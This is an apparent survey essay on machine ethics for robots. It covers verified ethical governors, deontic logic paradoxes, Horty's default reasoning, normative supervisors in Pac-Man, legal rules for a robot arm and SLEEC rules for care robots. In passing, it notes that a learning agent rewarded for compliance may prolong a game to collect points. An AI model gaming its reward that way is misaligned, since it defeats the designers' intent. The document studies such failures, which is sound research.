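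Bremner and colleagues completed the three-task proofs by assuming that the comparisons are consistent, so that if task 1 is safer than task 2, and task 2 is safer than task 3, then task 1 is safer than task 3. Each proof still took between 64 and 77 hours. In a supplement, they argue informally that distances and times behave this way, as long as no two tasks have the same score.

The Save Human trial compared five tasks, more than the proofs cover. This is probably harmless because the module chooses a task only if it beats every other task. Any guarantee its rules provide for each pair of tasks should therefore hold for any number of tasks.

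### An aircraft that ranks broken principles

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had earlier applied model checking to an unmanned aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They assume that the aircraft's ordinary plans are ethical and comply with the Rules of the Air. If none of those plans applies or works, the aircraft's BDI agent asks a planner for new ones. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent prefers the plan whose most serious concern ranks lower. If two plans tie, the agent prefers the one with fewer violations at that rank, and if those numbers are also equal, it compares the plans at the next rank down.

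In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the area to the right. The planner offers three plans:

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with rank (4 is the most serious) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damaging itself (1), hitting airport equipment (2) |
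| Turn right | Damaging itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Continue | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

The aircraft turns left because the most serious concern it risks violating by doing so has rank 2. Continuing would violate only one concern, but it is the most serious of all.

The agent records only whether a plan risks violating a concern, so a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the manned aircraft counts as much as a near-certainty, and hitting one person counts as much as hitting fifty. This makes the ranking easy to check, but it is a poor guide when every plan carries some small risk to people.

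The proofs concern another scenario, in which an intruder flies straight at the aircraft. The rules require a turn to the right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three alternatives. A left turn breaks the right-turn rule (2), and a return to base risks hitting an aircraft (4). An emergency landing risks hitting an aircraft (4) or objects on the ground (3), and breaks a rule about low flying (2). The model checker varied which manoeuvres succeeded and covered 54 states, taking 21 to 25 seconds for each of four properties. Together, the properties mean that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried alternative violates one at least as serious.

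These four properties do not guarantee that the agent picks the most ethical plan. If the left turn failed and the agent chose the emergency landing, all four would still hold, because returning to base also risks hitting another aircraft. But landing is the worse plan, since it carries every risk that returning does and has two further faults. Dennis and colleagues note that similar properties could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

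### What a proof leaves out

Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they think a proof can show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". This is true only in a limited sense, because the proof shows that the agent chooses according to its beliefs and its ranking, either of which could be wrong.

In Save Human, the robot believes the human is safe because she has stopped. A real person might stop to let the robot pass and then walk on into danger. The proof would still hold, because it covers only what the robot does if it believes she is safe.

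A proof can't show that a ranking is bad either. The code printed for the brake-failure scenario has the ranks in reverse, with damage to the aircraft itself at 4 and hitting a manned aircraft at 1. This must be a slip, since the aircraft turns left in the published account. But an agent that used those numbers would continue towards the manned aircraft, and a model checker could still prove that it followed its policy.

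Someone also has to state the property correctly. The formula that Bremner and colleagues print for the First Law swaps the two tasks. The formulas for all three laws also mention a belief called "current_plan", whereas the module's rules create one called "current_task". If the checker used the formulas as printed, they would hold trivially, because the agent never has a belief about a current plan. These may be only printing errors, and the archived code could show whether they are.

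The ranking can be wrong even when it comes from the people it affects, as Dennis shows with an example in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. A smart home rates people's safety at +10 and their having to leave the house at −1, which both seem reasonable. It also follows the doctrine of double effect, so it must not intend anything bad. In a fire, people can become safe only by leaving, so the home would have to intend their leaving, which it rates as bad, and it doesn't evacuate them. Dennis and Fisher (2024) likewise argue that collecting stakeholders' values isn't enough to guarantee a correct system. Dennis suggests also checking that safety overrides other concerns and testing the system on specific cases.

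### Missing and mistaken beliefs

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, October 2026) adds beliefs to deontic logic to deal with what an agent doesn't know. A norm can then depend on what the agent believes or considers possible. In the paper's example, a driverless car knows that an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind, but has no belief about whether there is a cyclist on its right. One norm requires the car to move right for the emergency vehicle, with a penalty of 1 for breaking it. Another forbids moving right if a cyclist is there, with a penalty of 2.

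| | No cyclist | Cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent minimises the worst-case cost, so the car doesn't move right. If no cyclist is there, this is the best choice given its beliefs but not given the facts. Engesser and Ciabattoni use the worst case because the possibilities need not be equally likely. But a car's sensors often provide some evidence about how likely a cyclist is, and the worst case ignores it. If the probability is *p*, moving right has an expected cost of 2*p*, which is less than 1 whenever *p* is below 0.5. (A cost of 2 is very low for endangering a cyclist. With a cost of 1,000, *p* would have to be below 0.001.)

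Engesser and Ciabattoni remove the mismatch by rewriting the norms to refer to the car's beliefs. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule one out. Not moving right then breaks no norm, whether judged by the car's beliefs or by the facts. They prove that, under certain conditions, the two perspectives always agree. Roughly, the norms must depend only on the agent's own beliefs, and those beliefs must be true, though they may be incomplete. Standard optimisation software could then find the best action, but they have not yet implemented this.

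The rewritten norms handle missing information better than mistaken beliefs. Suppose the car wrongly believes that the way is clear, moves right and hits a cyclist. Judged by the facts, it has violated the original norms, with a penalty of 2. But it has not violated the rewritten norms, because it did what its beliefs required. A designer would need to keep the original norms as well, at least for judging the car afterwards.

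### Ranked rules for the refused dose

We can apply the Asimov ranking to the refused dose by measuring danger as expected harm and treating the resident's request for secrecy as an order. Notifying the nurse has an expected harm of 0.2, and reminding the resident later has 0.8. The First Law seems to require notifying the nurse, but the result depends on how much expected harm is acceptable.

| Highest harm that is good enough | What decides | Choice |
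|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | First Law: neither is good enough, and notifying is less harmful | Notify |
| 0.5 | First Law: only notifying is good enough | Notify |
| 1.0 | Second Law: both are good enough, so the order counts | Remind later |

Bremner and colleagues introduced these thresholds to stop small changes in sensor readings from affecting the robot too much. Here the threshold determines whether the robot keeps a man's secret.

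Under the aircraft's method, the robot's choice depends on whether the planner ignores small risks. Suppose serious harm has rank 2 and betraying a confidence has rank 1. Both options risk serious harm, and notifying the nurse also betrays a confidence, so the robot reminds him later. But if the planner ignores risks below 5%, it labels reminding him later (10%) as a risk of serious harm and notifying the nurse (2.5%) only as a betrayal, so the robot notifies the nurse.

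A layer that can propose its own actions can also propose talking to the resident. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a home-support robot might check that a smoker knows the dangers and, if he does, leave him to smoke. The care robot could similarly ask whether the resident knows what missing this dose might do. But his answer would make no difference under the First Law, which forbids the robot to let a person come to harm, even by his own informed choice.

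If the designer does want the person's answer to matter, the wording of the norm determines what the robot may do when that answer is unclear. The robot may still call the nurse under "Don't notify if you believe he understands the risk", but not under "Don't notify if he might understand the risk".

The ethical black box would record both the refusal and the request for secrecy, and Bremner and colleagues want such records to be open to outside scrutiny. An investigator could therefore read the resident's secret even if the robot kept it from the nurse.

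## Reasons and exceptions in robots that learn by reward

People can read a BDI agent's rules because somebody wrote them down, whereas a robot trained by reinforcement learning has only tendencies that earned it reward. Several research groups have tried to combine the two approaches by attaching a module of explicit duties to a learned controller. Deontic logic seems a natural language for such a module, but its standard version can't handle duties that conflict or duties that arise when somebody breaks another duty.

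### Conflicts and broken duties

Standard deontic logic treats O(*a*) and O(not-*a*) as a contradiction, so it can't represent a real conflict of duties. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) shows that dropping the rule that excludes conflicts doesn't help much. It starts with two principles that seem harmless. The first is that if you ought to do X, and doing X entails doing Y, you ought to do Y. The second is that if you ought to do X and ought to do Y, and the two are consistent, you ought to do both. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to meet him.

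1. You ought to meet Sam, so by the first principle you ought to meet him or throw him into a canal.
2. You could do that without meeting him. By the second principle, you therefore ought to meet him or throw him into a canal, and also not meet him.
3. The only way to do this is to throw him into a canal, so by the first principle you ought to do that.

The duty to throw Sam into a canal was an arbitrary example, so a robot with one conflict among its rules could derive almost any duty this way.

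The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the other problem in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets it out as four statements about a man called Jones, where *g* means that he goes to help his neighbours and *t* means that he tells them he is coming.

1. Jones ought to go: O(*g*).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(*g* → *t*).
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them: ¬*g* → O(¬*t*).
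4. He doesn't go: ¬*g*.

All four could easily be true together. But in the logic they lead to a contradiction, because the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours and the last two imply that he ought not to.

The third statement is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains as a duty that applies if something wrong is the case. Duties to apologise, pay a fine or limit the damage are examples. Robots need them because every robot will sometimes fail, and its rules should cover what it does next.

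One response is to allow only one of the two clashing inferences, either the step from one duty to another or the step from a fact to a duty. Allowing only the step from a fact to a duty has a troubling result. Suppose Doe is going to kill his mother, and that if he kills her he ought to do it gently. It follows that he ought to kill her gently, although he could still leave her alone. If we allow only the step from one duty to another, we can't derive what Jones ought to do once he has stayed at home. A compromise allows the step from a fact to a duty only when nobody can still change the fact.

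Assigning times to the duties doesn't remove the puzzle, because it also arises for rules that don't depend on timing. For example, a neighbourhood may have rules that there ought to be no dogs, that there ought to be no warning signs if there are no dogs, and that there ought to be warning signs if there are dogs. Thomason and a co-author argue that no definitive solution has emerged because the puzzle is several problems.

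### Reasons as default rules

John Horty's logic avoids both difficulties by starting from reasons. A default rule δ: X → Y makes the fact X a reason for doing Y that other reasons can defeat. A default theory consists of the known facts *W*, a set of defaults *D*, and an ordering < on the defaults, where δ₁ < δ₂ means that δ₂ has priority over δ₁.

A *scenario* S is a set of defaults that an agent might act on. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which applies Horty's logic to learning agents, sets out how to test one. Relative to S, a default is:

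- *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of S
- *conflicted* if the facts and the conclusions of S imply the opposite of its own conclusion
- *defeated* if a triggered default with higher priority, together with the facts, implies the opposite of its conclusion
- *binding* if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated.

A set of defaults S is a *proper scenario* if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to S. An ideal reasoner would act on a proper scenario.

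Nair and Horty describe someone who has arranged to have lunch with Emma and, on the way, finds her friend Max drowning in a canal. Write *p* for the promise, *d* for Max's danger, *m* for meeting Emma and *r* for rescuing Max. The theory is:

*W* = {*p*, *d*, ¬(*m* ∧ *r*)}

δ₁: *p* → *m*

δ₂: *d* → *r*

δ₁ < δ₂

There are four possible scenarios.

| Scenario | Binding defaults | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
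| Neither default | δ₂ | No |
| δ₁ only | None | No |
| δ₂ only | δ₂ | Yes |
| Both | None | No |

In the second row, δ₂ defeats δ₁, but δ₂ is conflicted because meeting Emma rules out the rescue. In the last row, the two conclusions contradict the facts, so both defaults are conflicted. Only the third scenario is proper, so the woman ought to rescue Max. Without the priority, the second and third scenarios would both be proper, and the logic would leave both options open to her without generating strange new duties.

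The outweighed promise still calls for an apology, which we can represent with a third default, δ₃: ¬*m* → *a*, where *a* is apologising to Emma. Rescuing Max implies missing lunch, which triggers δ₃. The only proper scenario is now {δ₂, δ₃}, so she ought to rescue Max and apologise.

Chisholm's puzzle has a similar solution. We can write Jones's duties as a default to go, a default from going to telling, and a default from not going to not telling. With no other facts, he ought to go and tell. If *W* includes the fact that he hasn't gone, the first default is conflicted, the second is not triggered, and he ought not to tell, so no contradiction arises. However, his duty to go disappears from the conclusions once he has failed to go, so a program that needs to record the failure must also keep the list of triggered defaults. Whoever enters the facts must leave out predictions, because counting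 "Doe will kill his mother" as a fact brings back the ugly result.

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) takes a related route and writes duties as constraints that other considerations can pre-empt.

A reason can also lose its force when no stronger reason opposes it. If Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, you have a reason to believe it. If you then learn that Eric can't tell birds from other objects, you lose that reason, although you still have no reason to think Tweety isn't a bird. Philosophers call this *undercutting*. Nair and Horty use it to argue that simple weighing can't capture how reasons interact.

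### One number for every reason

Reinforcement learning instead uses a single number, the reward, and this can handle Chisholm's puzzle. For example, a designer could deduct 10 points if Jones doesn't go, 2 if he goes unannounced and 3 if he announces a visit he doesn't make.

| | Tells | Doesn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Goes | 0 | −2 |
| Doesn't go | −13 | −10 |

The best option is to go and tell, and if he stays at home, silence is better. One ranking gives both pieces of advice. (Logicians have used rankings like this since the 1960s, although Won, in *Chisholm’s Paradox Revisited*, argues that they still don't represent ordinary reasoning about broken duties adequately.)

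An option's score doesn't show the reasons behind it. In the standard set-up, each action in each state has one reward. Knoks and Slavkovik consider treating that reward as a reason for or against the action. There would then be only one reason per action, whereas most choices involve several. Going for a run, for example, is good for your health but uncomfortable. The reasons would also all be of one kind, so they could always be added up, while promises and harms seem to differ in kind. Suppose a rescue earns 100 points but involves breaking a promise, which loses 10. The total is 90, the same as for a slightly less valuable rescue that breaks no promise, but only the first rescue calls for an apology.

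Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate a further problem with "Cake or Death", a test case that David Abel and two colleagues published in 2016. An agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. It can bake, kill, or ask a companion which is ethical. Baking earns 1 point in the state where baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 in the state where killing is. If the two states are equally likely, asking is free and wrong choices earn nothing, the expected rewards are:

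- Bake at once: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Kill at once: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- Ask, then do what is ethical: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Abel and his colleagues consider it sensible for the agent to ask first. But under that policy, the agent kills three people if its companion says so. Since the reward is supposed to be the true measure of ethics, killing is then the morally best action. Knoks and Slavkovik allow that the example may be deliberately comic, or may only represent what the agent thinks possible. Even so, an agent that couldn't ask would kill whenever it thought the chance *p* that killing was ethical exceeded one in four, because 3*p* is then greater than 1 − *p*.

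Nothing in the reward function shows that 3 is a terrible number. A defender of reward could fairly blame the designer for choosing it, but to see the mistake, someone has to consult reasons that the agent doesn't have.

Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give an agent a separate reward function for each value and rank the values. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer using several reward functions to using a single one because each can stand for a different kind of reason. But they object to the fixed ranking, since a child's welfare can matter more than a promise in one situation and less in another.

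### A learned controller with a module for reasons

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) uses Horty's defaults to govern a learning agent. In her simulated world, a robot carries packages across a narrow bridge. People wander around and sometimes stand on the bridge. Sometimes they fall into the river, where they soon drown unless the robot rescues them. If the robot bumps into someone on the bridge, it may push that person into the river.

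Reinforcement learning teaches the robot to deliver packages. A separate ethics module receives morally relevant facts as sentences, such as "there is a person in the water" (D) and "there is a person on the bridge" (B). Its two defaults are:

δ₁: D → rescue the person

δ₂: B → don't push anyone off the bridge

The module works out which duties are binding and then controls the robot in one of two ways. It enforces the ban on pushing as a constraint through *shielding*, which removes any action that would break the constraint before the robot can choose it. Shielding can only remove actions, so when the defaults require a rescue, the module hands control to a second neural network, which has learned by reward how to carry one out. The robot then stops delivering and goes to the person in the water.

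The robot learns these defaults from a *moral judge*, such as a group of people affected by the system. If the robot rolls past a drowning man because it has no rule about drowning, the judge tells it that the man's danger was a reason to rescue him, and the module adds δ₁. If someone on the bridge later blocks the way to a drowning person and the robot waits when the judge thinks it should have hurried, the judge tells it that the rescue had priority, and the module records δ₂ < δ₁.

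This is more informative than the verdicts the Andersons collected from ethicists, because Dargasz's judge also names the reason.

In the first tests, the prototype acquired its defaults from feedback and behaved as the resulting duties required. Dargasz compared it with an agent trained on combined moral and practical rewards, and concluded that reasoning from defaults generalises better to new situations. The tests also exposed limitations in the design and implementation.

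However, the judge in these tests was a program with its own rules, so the tests showed that the robot could recover rules from a consistent teacher. A group of people would disagree with one another and sometimes contradict themselves. If one judge ranks rescue first and another ranks it second, no ordering can satisfy both.

Each correction also applies to cases very different from the one that prompted it. Suppose the judge prefers rescue in a case where the man on the bridge could easily step aside. The robot will then prioritise rescue even when hurrying has a 90% chance of knocking him into the river and waiting would only reduce the chance of a successful rescue from 95% to 90%. Dargasz says the fixed priority makes the robot reliable, because the same morally relevant facts always lead to the same duties. But she recognises that probabilities like these affect what people think the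 robot should do, and suggests that priorities could later be based on expected outcomes. At present the robot has the same fault that Knoks and Slavkovik found in ranked rewards.

Horty's logic can fix this without going back to reward, because *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) lets priorities themselves be the conclusions of default rules. The robot could have one default that ranks rescue first and another that reverses the ranking if hurrying would probably push someone in. Somebody would still have to supply these rules and decide what counts as "probably".

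Dargasz argues that training by moral rewards commits a designer to consequentialism and that rule-based systems commit one to deontology, while reasons commit one to neither. Her claim about rule-based systems is hard to accept, because the ones she has in mind use ranked defeasible rules, as her own module does, and a consequentialist could write the premises of either. Her robot differs from those systems in that it learns its rules from corrections.

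### A Pac-Man that may not eat ghosts

The main rule-based system is the normative supervisor, which Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues present in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating pellets and loses if it touches a ghost. After eating a power pellet, the player can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The supervisor's main rule forbids eating ghosts, which makes the player "vegan".

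At each step, the supervisor receives the positions of the player and the ghosts and the list of possible moves. It applies the abstract rule to those moves by using further rules about which moves count as which actions. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is on the square to the north or adjacent to that square. A theorem prover derives which moves the rules forbid. The supervisor removes those, and the learned controller picks the remaining move with the highest expected score.

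Neufeld and colleagues used two trained players, a "hungry" one that had learned to hunt edible ghosts and a "safe" one that had learned to avoid all ghosts. Each row covers 100 games.

| Player and rule | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1,503.5 | 1.70 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0 |
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.05 |
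| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1,193.4 | 0.03 |
| Hungry, may not eat the blue ghost | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 blue, 0.79 orange |
| The same, plus a ban on dangerous areas | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0 blue, 0.88 orange |

The hungry player scored 292 fewer points a game under the vegan rule, which forbids eating ghosts. Without the rule, it ate an average of 1.70 ghosts a game, worth 340 points. Giving them up accounts for the whole loss, so the supervisor doesn't seem to have made it play worse. Changing the rule to protect only the blue ghost required no retraining, which is an advantage over building norms into the reward.

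The zero in the second row is less reliable. The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it can let the player enter a corridor where edible ghosts close in from both sides and every move counts as eating one. Under the same rule, the safe player still ate three ghosts in 100 games, and the difference between three and zero could easily be due to chance.

When no move complies, the supervisor picks the "lesser evil". It scores each move by the number of rules the move obeys minus the number it breaks, and allows the move with the highest score. This works for ghosts because there is only one rule. With more rules it could go badly wrong, because the score treats all rules as equally serious. For example, the supervisor would choose a move that kills somebody, which breaks one rule, over a move that makes the robot late and takes it off the path, which breaks two. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP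 with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor with *weak constraints*, which the player may break for a penalty, and tests it over 1,000 games.

Another violation happened because the player reached the power pellet and the blue ghost at the same moment. The ghost wasn't edible until the player had already moved, so the rule never applied. Neufeld and colleagues found such cases in the supervisor's log and wrote a new rule that keeps the player away from four risky places. With the new rule, there were no violations in 100 games, but the average score fell by 78 points.

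A better way to avoid traps is to have the player learn about the rules in training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) makes compliance a second objective alongside the game score. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) penalize the player for each violation, including violations of contrary-to-duty obligations. They don't reward compliance, because a player that earns points for complying may prolong the game to collect more. They also drop the strict ranking of norms used in earlier work. Under a strict ranking, a player that can't avoid some risk of breaking the top norm ignores its task and every lesser norm to reduce that risk slightly. Their replacement brings back weighing, so that a large improvement on a lesser norm can outweigh a tiny loss on a higher one.

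### Legal rules for a robot arm

Pac-Man's supervisor has the exact position of everything, which a real robot doesn't. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured how much this matters. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, and the centre cell is off limits. The robot's only inputs are a camera image and the state of its own joints. A neural network called a *world model* predicts the result of each push, and a small additional network extracts the cube's position from that prediction. The legal rules then apply to the predicted position.

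The rules include exceptions. A green sign permits the cube to enter the centre, and the cube can earn a green sign by first visiting a checkpoint without breaking the law. A contrary-to-duty rule also requires the cube to leave the centre if it is there illegally.

Waldner and colleagues ran each of three agents 400 times. The first ignored the law, the second treated each predicted violation as a penalty, and the third discarded any push it predicted would be illegal. The last column covers only the ban on the centre cell.

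| Agent | Cube reached the goal | Cube stayed out of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Pays a price for violations | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discards illegal pushes | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Filtering produced more compliance than pricing but cost more completed tasks, partly because a violation turned the sign red and stopped the robot.

The filtering agent complied with the full set of rules in 64.7% of runs. When it had perfect knowledge of the cube's position, it complied in 93%, so most of its violations came from faulty predictions. The predictions were off by 3.1 cm on average, in cells 13.3 cm wide. A 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%.

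The contrary-to-duty rule was affected most. It required the filtering agent to leave the centre 129 times. In 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there, so the robot was repairing a violation it hadn't committed, even though the logic was working correctly.

An engineer's interpretation of even a seemingly clear rule, "Keep out of the centre", also changed the result by 29 percentage points. The filtering agent complied in 65.5% of runs, but in 94.8% of the same runs if only the middle of the cube had to stay out of the centre cell.

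These rules can also conflict. When there is a red sign, the robot is obliged to enter the centre, which the basic rule forbids. A further rule resolves this by requiring the robot to stop moving. Stopping is sensible for an arm with a cube, but on Dargasz's bridge it would leave someone to drown.

### Whether a filter gives the robot a reason

A robot can comply with a rule without acting for the reason behind it. Even without a supervisor, the safe Pac-Man almost always complies with the "vegan" rule against eating ghosts. The rule plays no part in this, because the safe Pac-Man avoids ghosts only because it learned that they are dangerous and never learned that some are edible.

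One way to test whether a reason affects behavior is to remove it. Without the rule, the hungry player goes from eating 0 ghosts a game to eating 1.70, while the safe player goes only from 0.03 to 0.05. The rule therefore explains the hungry player's restraint. It only partly explains what the player does instead, because the supervisor removes the forbidden moves and the points determine which of the remaining moves the player makes. Dargasz's robot comes closer to acting for a reason, because the fact that someone is in the water both starts the rescue and rules out other actions.

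Dargasz accepts that a robot has no motives in the human sense, but claims that its action is morally justifiable if normative reasons support it sufficiently. That seems the right standard for a machine, but the robot can't meet it just by following its defaults. If the judge taught it that a late package is a reason to push people off bridges, it would follow that default too. Still, the defaults give investigators something definite to criticise, which a reward total doesn't.

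### The refused dose as two defaults

In the refused-dose example, let *s* be the fact that the resident asked for secrecy and *h* the fact that missing the dose could seriously harm him. Two defaults cover the choice:

δ₁: *s* → don't notify the nurse

δ₂: *h* → notify the nurse

If δ₁ < δ₂, the robot must notify the nurse, and if δ₂ < δ₁, it must not. If neither has priority, it may do either. This reasoning does not use the figures 0.8 and 0.2, which matter only when somebody decides whether a 10% chance of harm is enough to make *h* true.

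The priority could depend on whether the man understands the risk. If he does, a further default might put δ₁ first. If he is confused, his confusion may undercut his request, so that it gives the robot little or no reason for silence. It may then be wrong to say that the danger to his health outweighs the request.

A third default can cover what the robot should do afterward. If it notifies the nurse although he asked it not to, it ought to tell him that it did.

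If secrecy takes priority, a filter removes the option of notifying the nurse and leaves everything else to the learned controller. If the controller is rewarded for the number of doses residents swallow, the two defaults would not stop it from reminding the resident every minute or hiding the pill in his soup.

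## A care robot governed by rules with exceptions

Dargasz's robot learns its defeasible rules from a judge's corrections, but people can also write such rules, with their exceptions, before the robot starts work. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) credits the best-known method for this to Beverley Townsend's group at the University of York, which introduced it in 2022. The group calls the results SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they cover.

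Its main example is a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot can talk with the user, open and close the curtains, and call a support team. It monitors the user through cameras and a smartwatch.

### From a principle to a rule

The method has five steps:

1. *Choose the principles.* The York group starts with Ross's seven duties and adds others, such as autonomy and privacy, from laws, professional codes and local customs.
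2. *Connect them to what the robot can do.* Autonomy is too general to program, so the team picks a proxy for it, such as following the user's instructions. The robot can hear instructions and move curtains, which gives a first rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them.
3. *Look for concerns.* Users, carers, lawyers and other stakeholders consider what could go wrong. Open curtains might expose an undressed user to people outside.
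4. *Settle the conflict.* Autonomy favours opening the curtains and privacy favours leaving them closed. The stakeholders judge which matters more in this setting.
5. *Add an exception.* The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why.

The stakeholders then take the longer rule back to step 3. Someone points out that a refusal could badly upset the user, so they add another exception requiring the robot to open the curtains if she is highly distressed. They stop when no further exception seems worth adding.

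Philosophers call this specification, which means making a general principle more precise for a particular setting. People did the weighing in step 4, and the robot only checks which conditions hold.

The robot also doesn't look for better options. Under the finished rule, it opens the curtains on an undressed person when she may be too upset to think about who is outside. Its job is to help her dress, so it could offer her a robe first, but only if somebody thinks of that and writes it into the rule.

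### What "unless" means

Troquard and colleagues discuss the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". It seems to imply that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome, but the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may then join remotely. So the sentence means only that she attends if she isn't in Rome. The logician W. V. O. Quine therefore read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which is logically the same as "A or B".

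This reading fails when a rule has two exceptions. One could translate the curtain rule as a single statement, "the robot opens the curtains, or the user is undressed, or she is highly distressed". One could also use two statements, "the robot opens the curtains or the user is undressed" and "the robot opens the curtains or she is highly distressed". Assadi and Inverardi (2026) object in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* that these translations aren't equivalent. Neither gives the intended rule, as the table shows for a user who has asked for open curtains.

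| User | One long "or" | Two "or" statements | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed, calm | Open | Open | Open |
| Dressed, highly distressed | Nothing required | Open | Open |
| Undressed, calm | Nothing required | Open | Keep closed and explain |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Nothing required | Nothing required | Open |

The long statement allows the robot to ignore a dressed user who is upset, because her distress already makes the statement true. The two statements require it to open the curtains when a user is calm and undressed, which the first exception was meant to prevent.

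Troquard and colleagues solve the problem with the words "in which case". They translate "A unless B, in which case C" as two conditionals: if not B, then A, and if B, then C. Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that she is dressed and *h* that she is highly distressed. Let *o*, *n* and *s* be the obligations to open the curtains, not to open them, and to explain. The curtain rule is then:

(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

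Whenever she asks, exactly one of the three parts applies. Assadi and Inverardi prefer a chain of "if" and "else": if she is dressed, open the curtains; else, if she is not highly distressed, keep them closed; else open them. This chain gives the same four verdicts as the corrected version, so their objection counts only against plain "or".

Researchers disagree about what happens when a later exception holds and an earlier one doesn't. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) applies the last exception that holds. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) applies an exception only if all the earlier ones also hold.

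The curtain rule gives the same result either way, but a mealtime rule that De Sanctis and colleagues wrote for patients with diabetes does not. If a patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds him, with three exceptions:

- unless he is asleep, in which case it gently wakes him
- unless he is in REM sleep, in which case it lets him sleep and informs a nurse
- unless he is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case it alerts the nurse.

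On De Sanctis and colleagues' reading, the robot alerts the nurse to the risk of hypoglycaemia only if the patient is in REM sleep. If he is awake, it just reminds him to eat. On the other reading, the robot alerts the nurse whenever he is at risk, which is clearly safer. Their reason for their reading comes from a similar rule about exercise, where they want the robot to encourage a tired patient before it suspends the session. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. But a nurse who read the mealtime rule in English would probably not guess that it works this way.

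### Degrees of distress

"Undressed" and "highly distressed" have no sharp boundaries. Assadi and Inverardi handle them with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. The user rates how much each kind of clothing contributes to being dressed and sets the threshold for counting as dressed. In their example, a top counts for 0.4, trousers or a skirt for 0.5, and a dress for 1. Only the highest value in each category counts, so a second pair of socks adds nothing. A shirt and trousers together score 0.9, which is above the example's threshold of 0.8, so a person wearing them counts as dressed.

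Their printed program doesn't quite do this. It counts down by one at every step, even when the step only deletes a garment it has already counted, so it can stop too early. For example, it classifies someone in a shirt and trousers as undressed until she puts on socks.

To measure distress, the robot uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It works out how far each reading is low, medium or high (or how far the person is young, middle-aged or old). A table of rules assigns every combination a distress level *D* of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Each rule gets a weight *w*, which is the lowest degree to which any of its four conditions holds, and the robot takes the weighted average:

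*D*\* = Σ *w*ᵢ*D*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

In the worked example, the score is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed. Assadi and Inverardi justify the threshold by saying that high distress dominates above it, but their formula doesn't support this. If only the medium and high rules apply, they have equal weight at 0.65, so at 0.635 medium distress still has 55% of the weight.

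The proposal lets a user set her own standard of dress, which improves on a fixed definition. But the robot turns each score back into a yes or no before it applies the curtain rule, so it never compares how distressed she is with how exposed she would be. The readings are also doubtful measures of distress. A fever raises both temperature and heart rate, so the robot might open the curtains while a woman with flu is undressed, even if she is calm.

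### Checking the rules against each other

Calinescu and colleagues describe tools that look for faults in a set of rules before anyone builds the robot. Their example is ALMI, a prototype that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules concern emergencies:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

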